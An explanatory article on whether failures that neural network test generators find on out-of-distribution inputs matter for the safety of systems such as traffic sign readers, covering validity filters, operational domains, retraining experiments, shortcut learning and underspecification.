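# Whether Failures That Neural Network Tests Find Outside the Training Distribution Matter for Safety

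## How tests find failures outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution failure is a wrong output that a neural network gives on an input unlike its training examples. Software engineers look for such failures in networks meant for cars, aircraft and other machines that can hurt people. They write programs called test input generators, which create or alter images to find ones that a network gets wrong. Some of these images are ordinary, such as a slightly blurred stop sign. Others look like nothing that a camera on a road would record, and researchers disagree about whether failures on these images matter for safety.

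### Why a network always gives an answer

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its developers gather labeled examples and treat them as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which nobody can write down in full. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The network then tends to be right on new inputs from the same distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this interpolation. The network extrapolates outside the training set, which he describes as "basically guessing".

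For an image $x$, the network's last layer produces one score $z_c$ for every class $c$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into values that behave like probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model outputs the class with the highest value. Because the values always add up to one, the listed classes share all of the probability whatever the image shows, leaving nothing for "none of these". *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes this geometrically, with softmax dividing the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes. Valdenegro-Toro calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption. For example, a model that has learned only cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed.

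Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs, as when a function that computes square roots of positive numbers raises an error on a negative one. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that a classifier has no such check and accepts any input with the right number of pixels and colour channels. For example, an animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal.

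A network can also be highly confident when it labels an input unlike its training data. *GIM* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. It gave points from a fourth cluster one of the three known labels with high confidence, and did the same across large regions that contained no training points. The network had learned the boundaries between classes, but its training did not require it to learn what each class looks like. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) reports a similar error by a system that recognises 41 classes of Indian traffic signs. On road video, the system labelled a decorative blue board as a "direction" sign at 89% confidence. It can fix a label across frames once its confidence passes 60%, so the error would have persisted. The system labelled another board, whose format was absent from its training data, "unknown"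 at 91% confidence. An "unknown" label therefore helps only when the unfamiliar object does not look too much like a familiar one.

Models that learn from pictures paired with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP of 2021, are not limited to a fixed list of classes, because a user can add a class by typing its name. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that a concept's absence from a list therefore no longer settles whether such a model can recognise it. It proposes testing this directly by checking whether the similarity between the image and the concept's text exceeds a threshold set for that model. For traffic signs, typing the name is not enough for CLIP to recognise most images. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories. Given only the category names, CLIP picked the right one for under 7% of the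 images. After further training on the collection, it reached 95.3%.

### Three ways of generating tests

Most test generators start from seeds, which are existing inputs with known correct labels. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the program picks a seed, alters it, runs the network on the result, and repeats until it reaches a target or uses up its budget. Many generators guide this search with coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised, on the assumption that exercising more of it reveals more errors.

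A new image has no label of its own, so the generator assumes that a small change leaves the seed's label correct and counts any other output as a failure. Label preservation means that this assumption holds for a given image. The altered image may also no longer show anything a person could recognize. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the format of a standard set of handwritten digits. Nearly all of them look like static, so a search that starts from a recognizable image can easily produce an unrecognizable one.

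The oldest approach changes pixels directly. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole seed image, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or alters small squares. DLFuzz adds noise that raises the estimated chance of an error. The designers want changes too faint for a person to notice, so the search stays close to the seeds and leaves much of the input space untested. Riccio and Tonella consider the results more relevant to security than to everyday operation, because an attacker could craft such images but they would rarely occur on the road unless the camera malfunctioned.

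Other tools create test images with a generative model, a network trained to produce new images resembling its training set. The model builds each image from a short list of numbers, and changing those numbers slightly yields a related image. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the list, while Feature Perturbations changes values in the model's first layers, which correspond to high-level features of the picture. Both can produce realistic images far from any seed. But the changes can turn a 5 into a different digit, and the quality of the images is limited by the generative model. In a small trial with two assessors, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) raised the share of handwritten digits they accepted from 44% to 80% by staying near typical images.

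A generator can also edit a model of the scene and have a drawing program render it as an image. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, shifts the control points of its curves, and renders the drawing back into an image. Constraints on the drawing keep the result plausible. This approach requires a good model of the scene. Riccio and Tonella had one for digits but found none for the varied photographs of ImageNet, which cover a thousand classes of object.

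### Three regions on one map

The operational design domain, or operational domain for short, is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives examples: environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO (2023), the international standards body, includes both static and dynamic attributes. A system may still meet conditions it wasn't designed for, so BSI (2023), the British standards body, has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the area where the system will actually run. FAME lists the two terms as synonyms, so readers may need to check which one an author means.

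*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the operational domain and two other regions in the space of possible inputs, such as images.

- The **operational domain** contains every image that complies with the stated conditions.
- The **in-distribution region**, $D_{ID}$, contains every image that comes from the same distribution as the training examples. An image outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD).
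- The **model scope**, $D_f$, contains every image on which one particular network $f$ is correct. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true label of $x$, then $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$.

Nobody can determine the model scope exactly, because that would require the true label and the network's output for every possible image. The in-distribution region, $D_{ID}$, does not depend on the network $f$. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a perfect OOD monitor as one that returns 0 for every image in $D_{ID}$ and 1 for all others. Because this definition does not involve $f$, a monitor could satisfy it and still pass images that the network misclassifies.

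An image can fall outside the training distribution because its appearance changes while the meaning of its contents stays the same. Engineers call this a covariate shift. For example, a sign-reading network trained on daytime photographs might encounter a familiar sign at night. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, such as a sign that a road authority introduced after the developers collected their data.

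Dario and colleagues place the in-distribution region inside the operational domain because developers generally collect training data to represent the domain. The model scope overlaps the in-distribution region but doesn't cover all of it, and they end it at the domain's border because inputs from outside the domain should never reach the network. They acknowledge that these are choices and write that, in theory, the domain and the in-distribution region are unrelated. The training set for their own runway detector supports this, since only about 64% of its images met the conditions of the operational domain before they removed the rest.

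The operational domain and the training distribution don't match because people describe the domain in words, by weather, road features and traffic, whereas the training distribution is a distribution over sensor readings. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the two as different kinds of thing. To achieve the desired nesting, *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) requires the detector to accept only inputs that lie inside the domain and about which the network is certain. For the dispute over test failures, a diagram in which all three regions can partly overlap is more useful than a nested one, because many of the contested inputs lie in areas that the nested diagram leaves out.

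Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use similar categories with different boundaries. W is everything a system could experience, C is the operational domain, and M is the part of C that the network's model of the world covers. M contains gaps, marked B, where training failed to teach the network something that its data contained. They count both these gaps and the uncovered part of C as out-of-distribution. Dario and colleagues would call a failure in such a gap an in-distribution error. Their usage is clearer because more data might fix sparse coverage in the training set but would not necessarily fix a fault in the training procedure.

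### One sign reader, four inputs

Hodge and colleagues illustrate their map with a traffic sign detector for the European market. Suppose a carmaker has trained the detector on European signs and limits its operational domain to European roads.

A common speed limit sign in daylight lies inside all three regions unless the network never learned that particular sign. Hodge and colleagues describe this kind of gap, which can occur when developers tune the training for the best overall score.

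A rare local sign is also inside the operational domain, but the training set has few pictures of it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet50, a standard image network, classified 92.6% of all images correctly but 83.8% of those from the rarest categories. CLIP's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 92.9%. A sign that is rare in the training distribution is thus more likely to fall outside the model scope, though most such signs still fall inside it.

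A Chinese sign is outside the operational domain and, for this sign-reading network, outside the training distribution, but it may still be inside the model scope. When Zhao and colleagues removed all Chinese images from the training data, ResNet50 still read about 93% of the signs in a Chinese test set correctly. That result seems to conflict with Valdenegro-Toro's statement that failure outside the training set is almost guaranteed. The likely explanation is that a Chinese speed limit sign is not very different from a Polish one. All the labels came from a single worldwide list, so the experiment tested unfamiliar versions of listed signs. A network cannot correctly label a sign whose meaning is missing from its list.

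Random noise has no true label, so it is outside the model scope, and it is also outside the training distribution. Whether it is outside the operational domain depends on how the engineers defined that domain. A domain defined as a set of images excludes noise, but one defined as a list of places and weather conditions includes a car whose camera fails and outputs noise on a clear morning in Munich.

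| Input to the European reader | In the operational domain? | In the training distribution? | Could a person label it? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common speed limit sign, daylight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Rare local sign on the class list | Yes | Barely | Yes | Usually |
| Chinese version of a listed sign | No | No | Yes | Often |
| Random noise | Depends on how engineers state it | No | No | No |

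### Out of distribution, invalid, or outside the domain

The table's fourth column concerns validity. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human who knows the field could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier. An input can be valid without being realistic, as when a heavily edited photograph of a dog looks absurd but still plainly shows a dog.

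Some authors instead define validity by the training distribution. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola (2021) used a generative model to judge validity and found that three testing techniques produced many invalid inputs. A check like this is called a validity filter when it discards generated inputs that it judges invalid during testing. The two definitions of validity often agree, but problems arise when they don't.

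DeepJanus, for example, turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white drawings. Two filters trained on the colour photographs rejected almost all of the drawings, but people could still read many of the numbers, so those drawings were valid despite being out of distribution. Conversely, some of Sinvad's images passed both filters although people saw no real object in them, because they combined familiar textures and edges in meaningless arrangements.

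Whether an input is in the operational domain is separate from both properties. A Chinese speed limit sign is valid but outside the domain. A German sign warning of migrating toads is inside the domain, because the car will pass it, but if the sign reader has no class for it, nobody can give it a label from the task, so it is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition.

A generated image may also no longer match its seed's label, which none of these three properties covers. For example, Sinvad changed one house number 5 into what people saw as a clear 1. The image is valid, and a network that outputs "1" is right, but a generator that keeps the seed's label records a failure.

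### The question in dispute

A deployed network seldom has to handle every input alone, because engineers can add a runtime monitor that accepts or rejects inputs or outputs while the system is in use. After a rejection, the system uses a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a human. A mistaken rejection triggers the fallback needlessly. Before deployment, developers must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. People disagree about how much a failure on a generated, out-of-distribution input should count in that argument.

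On one view, a failure that a test finds outside the training distribution is a false alarm, because nobody built the network to handle such inputs. Another view is that the failure exposes a real weakness, which naturally occurring inputs can also trigger in deployment, especially near the edge of the operational domain. A third view is that engineers should judge each failure individually, by how likely the system is to meet such an input and how much harm a wrong output would then do.

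## The case that these failures are false alarms

Engineers who dismiss out-of-distribution failures usually start from how ordinary programs handle invalid input. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa gave a full version of the argument in 2021. The specification of an ordinary component defines a set of valid inputs, $V$, and the correct result for each of them, and it requires an error, $e$, for any other input. The code checks whether an input is valid, then either computes the result or reports an error. A square root function that returns an error for a negative number is therefore working correctly.

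A neural network has only the logic, and its developers want it to be right on nearly all new inputs of the kind it learned from. For a network $N$, a specification $S$ and a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, the aim is

$$\Pr(N(i) = S(i) \mid i \in V) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the condition covers only valid inputs, and a wrong answer on an input outside $V$ does not violate it. The network also has no way to output $e$, so whatever it returns for an invalid input is wrong. Every network without that output fails the test, so the failure gives developers no reason to prefer a different one or to repair this one.

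Dola, Dwyer and Soffa define validity by the training distribution. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) use the same criterion in *Cats are not fish*, but they argue from the causes of errors. Some errors come from a poor model, and developers should fix those. Others come from outliers that the model cannot handle because its training data contained nothing like them. On this view, mislabeling a fish does not make a network defective if it has learned only cats.

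### How many generated tests fall outside the distribution

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa ran one tool from each of three families of test generator. DeepXplore generates images to make several networks disagree and to activate more neurons, whereas DLFuzz needs only one network. DeepConcolic adapts a method for finding inputs that make a program follow a chosen path. It started from a single seed with a twelve-hour limit, while the other two tools had 500 seeds from each dataset. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The researchers tested four networks for each dataset, all with at least 94% accuracy on ordinary test images.

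The validity filter was a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short description and the other rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and other images badly. The filter therefore rejected any generated test whose reconstruction probability, which is how likely the second network is to produce that image from the description, fell below a threshold.

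To set the threshold, the researchers needed images that were certainly foreign. They used pictures of clothing for the digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for the house numbers. They then chose the threshold that best balanced two errors, rejecting real images and accepting foreign ones. The filter rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures. For house numbers, the figures were 2.4% and 6.19%.

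The filter rejected 42% of the generated tests on average. As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model that computes an image's probability directly.

| Generated tests | Rejected by the autoencoder | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, both datasets | All | All |
| DLFuzz, digits | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | All |
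| DLFuzz, house numbers | 9–20% | Over 60% |
| DeepXplore, digits partly covered by a patch | Over 90% | A high share |
| DeepXplore, digits with small squares altered | Under 1% | None |

Both filters rejected everything that DeepConcolic, a published tool, produced. But they disagree badly about DLFuzz, even though both had separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. This is probably because telling a digit from a shirt is easy, whereas DLFuzz produces digits with faint noise, which lie somewhere between the two, and the threshold was never set using such images. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on the model behind the filter. The average of 42% also depends on which tools they ran, so it is a poor estimate of the share that another generator would produce.

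### What the rejected tests cost

Rejected tests take computing time to make and run but reveal little about how the network handles the inputs it was built for. They also take developers' time, because someone has to look at each failure and decide whether it shows a real fault. A developer who keeps opening pictures of static may stop using the tool and so miss the real failures it finds.

To make the search more productive, the researchers added the reconstruction probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, which pushed it toward images that both caused errors and resembled the training data. From the same 200 seeds per dataset, the modified tool found 5.6 times as many in-distribution failures on digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time to produce one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. This is the best practical argument for filtering, because even a sceptic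 would have to take seriously every failure that the modified tool reports. However, the same autoencoder both guided the search and determined which results counted as in-distribution, so the gain is real only to the extent that the autoencoder classifies images correctly.

A third problem involves neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a set level on at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this measure and justified it with the finding that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. All 10,000 ordinary test digits together covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. To reach higher coverage, a generator must activate neurons that ordinary digits leave inactive, and strange images are one way to do that.

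In ordinary software, an invalid input runs only the code that checks inputs and handles errors. A neural network has no such separation, so an invalid image can activate the same neurons as a valid one, and sometimes others. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa give an example with a network of 52 neurons. The first 100 in-distribution tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, a coverage ratio of 0.692. The first 100 out-of-distribution tests covered 35, including six new ones, which raised the combined ratio to 0.808. A team using this ratio to judge its testing would think the testing had become more thorough.

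The example is not typical of every setting. DLFuzz's out-of-distribution tests added no neurons to the same network's total. On house numbers, rejected tests from DeepXplore and DLFuzz raised neuron coverage by less than one percentage point. A finer measure, which divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into 100 bands, was easier to inflate. In the largest network, rejected DeepXplore tests raised it from 24.7% to 41.8%.

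The researchers found that invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons across all their networks, tools and measures. A third of all the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Excluding those, the figure is a little under 60%.

Inflated coverage also may not matter much. Guo and colleagues describe several studies in which neuron coverage had little connection with errors, including one that found no significant correlation with mistakes on natural images. If these studies are right, removing invalid tests will not make coverage a good guide to errors.

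Dola and others later proposed a replacement called Input Distribution Coverage, which uses an autoencoder to map the input distribution instead of measuring neurons. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) found that this score could predict how many faults a test set would reveal, and the predictions closely tracked the real rates ($R^2$ of at least 0.90). They had to fit a separate prediction model for each network, because the relation between score and faults varied widely.

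### What happens when developers retrain on these failures

Developers often add failed tests to the training set, so one way to judge a failure is by whether training on it improves the network. Berend and colleagues studied this with 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test images. Some ways of altering images tended to push them out of the training distribution, while others kept them inside it. Retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

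*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) gives more detail on a smaller experiment with MNIST and CIFAR-10. An out-of-distribution detector scored each generated image. Berend set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so that only 1% of the training images would count as out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-10, the detector removed 55.44% of the errors when neuron coverage guided the search and 9.76% when the finer, banded measure did.

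Berend then retrained each network on its original data plus 10,000 of the errors, and tested it on 2,000 other errors. Networks retrained on in-distribution errors were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on errors chosen at random. When all the added errors were out-of-distribution, accuracy dropped by 54.62% on average.

These results fit the false-alarm view, but other figures from the same experiment fit it less well. The detector also removed images that the network had classified correctly. With neuron coverage as the guide, the number of correctly classified images fell from 1,113 to 425 on CIFAR-10 and from 999 to 208 on MNIST. On MNIST, the detector removed 79% of the correctly classified images but only 13% of the errors. The networks therefore handled many images that the detector placed outside the distribution, which makes it harder to argue that no network could be expected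 to classify such images correctly. The 2,000 test images were also generated errors, so the accuracy figures measure resistance to more generated errors, not performance on natural images.

A recent experiment is evidence against the view that these failures are false alarms. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) altered images with effects such as fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness. They set no limit on how far an altered image could be from the original, and they counted every misclassification as a useful corner case. Retraining on these failures raised accuracy on other generated failures by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by only 0.37 points.

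The choice of seeds made a large difference. When the generator kept returning to a small group of seeds, retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by 21 points on average and by almost 43 on the hardest dataset. Berend's 10,000 out-of-distribution errors may also have done damage because many of them resembled one another, but Berend did not measure their variety. The comparison is limited because Vekariya and colleagues never separated failures inside the training distribution from those outside it, and many of the foggy or blurred pictures may have been inside.

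Even if retraining clearly showed that a set of images makes bad training material, that would only give developers a reason to keep them out of the training set. It would not rule out a car encountering a scene like one of those images on the road.

### What newer test generators assume

The idea that a failure should count only if the input is valid has spread well beyond these papers, but not every study applies it. Guo and colleagues surveyed studies of coverage-guided generators in 2025, and 36 of those studies counted failing inputs. Eighteen of the surveyed studies checked validity automatically and 18 checked it by hand, and ten of these did both. Going by the survey's lists, 16 of the 36 that counted failures made neither check, so their totals may include an unknown number of meaningless images.

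The meaning of "valid" has also shifted. Guo and colleagues ask that a test be meaningful, for instance recognisable to a person, and that it still look natural after being altered. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* requires inputs to be plausible and recognisable, and counts faults only among images that people have approved. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asks people whether each image still shows its original class. It treats a cartoon-like image as arguably invalid even when the object is easy to identify, and takes frequent "unsure" answers as a sign that the tests may be outside the valid domain.

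These researchers agree with Dola, Dwyer and Soffa that some failures should not count, but they use a different definition to decide which ones. The DeepJanus images of house numbers failed distribution checks even though people could read many of them, so the popularity of validity checks is not evidence that failures outside the training distribution are harmless.

### Who enforces the precondition

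The comparison with ordinary software assumes a way to reject invalid inputs, which the network lacks. In the specification that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa describe, a program must return $e$ for an invalid input. A square root function that returned 7 for a negative number would break its specification, even though the number was invalid. A network that labels static as a speed limit sign makes the equivalent error.

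Programmers sometimes write a function that doesn't check its input and instead state a precondition, a condition the caller must meet. If the caller doesn't meet it, the resulting failure isn't the function's fault. But this only moves the responsibility to the caller. Nothing guarantees what will appear in front of a camera on the road, so another part of the system has to check the input.

The best reply is to check inputs before they reach the network, and Dola and colleagues sketch a way to do this at the end of their paper. They use an out-of-distribution detector as a runtime monitor, and the system returns an error for any input the detector rejects. Failures outside the distribution are then false alarms, as the original argument claimed, because the network answers only for inputs inside the distribution.

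The reply does mean, though, that developers should move the tests that the filter rejects from the network's suite to the detector's. The researchers themselves write that the detector must be tested on a wider range of inputs than the network. If the detector lets one of those test images through, the system has failed on it, and the failure is not a false alarm.

Developers also can't assume that a detector of this type will work on other data. Generative models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the images they were trained on. For instance, an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher scores to house numbers. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa knew this and chose two datasets, digits and house numbers, on which the problem does not arise. That was a sensible way to study test generators, but their evidence therefore comes only from data on which such filters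 work unusually well.

### Whether "valid" can mean "in the training distribution"

A more basic objection is that the study's argument is circular. If "invalid" means "outside the training distribution" and invalid failures don't count, then failures outside the distribution are dismissed by definition. For example, a carmaker might promise that its sign reader works in snow but have hardly any pictures of snow in its training set. If a generator adds snow to a stop sign and the network misses it, a filter trained on the same set may well reject the picture. The results would then leave out the one test that exposed the gap.

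Berend and colleagues' distinction has the same problem. They set aside outliers that a model cannot handle "due to the lack of training data". That is a fair excuse when a cat classifier is shown a fish, but when a car's model fails in snow, the lack of data is itself the fault, and the carmaker is responsible for it.

Defenders of using the training distribution to define valid inputs can argue that nobody has a better definition. Developers use networks because they cannot write down what a stop sign looks like in pixels, and the training set is their most detailed description of what the network is for. They also try to collect data that represents the operational domain. If they do this well, few inputs that matter will lie outside the distribution, and those few will be rare. A team can check whether its data lacks snow, for example, by comparing the data with the list of conditions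 it has promised the system will handle. This takes less work than generating thousands of odd images and hoping that some reveal the gap.

This is a good answer for a team that has made the comparison and found its data complete. It doesn't justify applying the filter before the comparison, because the filter will hide the gaps the comparison is meant to reveal. Conditions also change after the team collects its data. Hu, Guo and colleagues compared methods of choosing new data for retraining and found that none was best under every data distribution, so a method that suits the original training distribution may not suit the one the system later encounters.

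A stronger answer is to take the precondition from somewhere other than the training data. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025), which Dola and Dwyer co-wrote, takes it from written requirements. One requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The "if" clause is the precondition. An image generator draws scenes that meet it, and a program checks whether the network accelerates.

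The team made this requirement looser than the Virginia traffic law it is based on. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the network only has to avoid speeding up; it doesn't have to brake. Any network that violates the requirement therefore also violates the law, and the developers cannot dismiss the failure by citing what the training set contained.

The generator still ties the test images to the training distribution. An off-the-shelf image model drew cars facing the wrong way and shifted the camera's viewpoint, so Mozumder and colleagues trained it further on the training images that met the precondition. They consider it an advantage that the resulting images stay within the network's training distribution, because this avoids misleading failures. But the written requirement applies to any car within 10 metres, including one in heavy snow, and a generator trained on pictures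 without snow is unlikely to draw such a scene.

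## The case that these failures reveal weaknesses that matter

The comparison with ordinary software can also support the view that these failures matter. Safety engineers test programs with inputs that a working machine should never produce, and record a defect if the program responds badly.

### Ordinary software has to cope with abnormal inputs

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, defined robustness in a 1990 glossary as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Tests on valid inputs can show that a program is accurate, but they don't measure its robustness to invalid ones.

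DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software, requires normal-range test cases, which check that the program works correctly on expected inputs, and robustness test cases, which check how it responds to abnormal inputs and conditions. In a robustness test, for example, testers might set a variable to a value outside its permitted range, start the system in an abnormal state, or try to provoke a change of state that the requirements forbid.

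Each of these tests has an expected result. Suppose an altitude sensor breaks and reports minus 90,000 feet. Under the requirements, the software might have to mark the reading as invalid and switch to a second sensor, and a tester can check whether it does. If the software commanded a steep climb instead, that would be a failure even though the reading was outside the valid range.

A classifier has no error response for a tester to check. Dola and colleagues took this as a reason not to blame the network for mislabelling static. An aviation engineer would conclude that the system lacks a required response, which someone has to add inside or outside the network.

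Ordinary problems can also shift a system's inputs away from its training data. Hodge and colleagues list several faults that can do this, including a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates more, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated can have the same effect. A validity filter that discards every noisy or blurred test image may therefore discard the images that most resemble those from a failing camera.

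The obvious objection is that there are endlessly many invalid images. Invalid altitudes fall into two groups, too low and too high, and testing a few values from each is usually enough because the code treats all values in a group the same way. Images of static are harder to group because a network's output for one is a poor guide to its output for another. Even a thousand passed tests would therefore be weak evidence about the rest.

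This is a good reason not to generate static at random, but a weaker reason to ignore faults that engineers can name. A team can list the ways its camera fails, such as a blocked lens or dead pixels, and test each one at several levels of severity. These tests won't cover every possible image, but tests on valid images don't either.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests cannot reveal

Unfamiliar inputs can also show what a network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise them, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

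In one experiment, researchers trained a three-layer network on 4,000 simple images, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the other two quarters. The network classified the training images with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 51.0% when the researchers placed the shapes anywhere in the image.

One would expect that figure from a network that had learned only the positions. About half of the randomly placed stars land in a quarter where stars belong, so a rule based on position gets those right and the others wrong. A second network, whose convolutional design makes position harder to use, scored 100% on both sets. Testing on ordinary images could not have distinguished the two networks, because position and shape always corresponded to the same label in those images.

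A moon in the top right corner is out-of-distribution for this training set, so a filter trained on the same images might discard it, although anyone can see that it is a moon. The network's failure on that image would then look like a false alarm, even though it exposed a basic fault in what the network had learned.

A medical classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe failed in the same way. It detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

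Even an image with no correct label can reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, which suggests the networks had learned to detect certain patterns rather than guitars. But they don't recommend such images as a general test, because they think a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended answer, and white noise has none. Their argument therefore supports testing on valid but unfamiliar images much more strongly than testing on meaningless ones.

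### When equally good networks fail differently

If a shortcut comes from the data, retraining the same network will probably reproduce it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that score equally well on ordinary test data. Which network it returns then depends on details nobody thought important, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

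The researchers illustrate this with a model of an epidemic that has two unknowns. One is $\beta$, the rate at which the infection spreads, and the other is $D$, the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

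Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the early data, but their forecasts diverge as people recover and fewer remain to infect. The share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% for the first pair and about 1.5% for the second. A program that fits the model to early data cannot distinguish the two pairs, so its answer depends on where its search began.

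D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, heavily altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements.

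| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

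The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its accuracy on the altered images. This weakens the claim that failures outside the training distribution give developers no reason to prefer one network over another. The claim may be true for static, which every classifier gets wrong, but a pixelated dog has a correct label, and some networks classify such images correctly more often than others.

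The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, whose photographs are closer to what a camera might record. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary photographs of the same classes. But two copies of the network disagreed on about 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of the ordinary ones in those classes. Some of that increase reflects lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two networks that are both wrong can give different answers.

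A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to a real deployment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A clinic that used the new camera could therefore get a better or worse diagnostic tool depending on the random seed used in training.

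More recent models have the same problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech recognition model, each trained on 460 hours of speech with a different random seed. On recordings from the same collection as the training data, the best and worst copies differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points. Three copies of a larger model differed by 0.06 points on the first collection and 2.66 on Common Voice.

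Seeds do not always make such a difference. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small language models, whose accuracy on four standard tasks was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had shown sudden jumps in error during training, so their developers had a warning. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that copies agreed closely on ordinary tests, so agreement on standard tasks gives developers little reason to assume that copies will agree on unfamiliar inputs.

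### Shortcuts in newer models

Models much larger than the tiny star and moon network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests five models that answer questions about images. All five scored 100% on ordinary pictures of subjects such as animals, logos and flags. The researchers then altered the pictures, for example by giving an animal an extra leg, and asked the models to count. Average accuracy fell to 17.05%. About three-quarters of the answers matched what the researchers had predicted from the familiar version of the subject.

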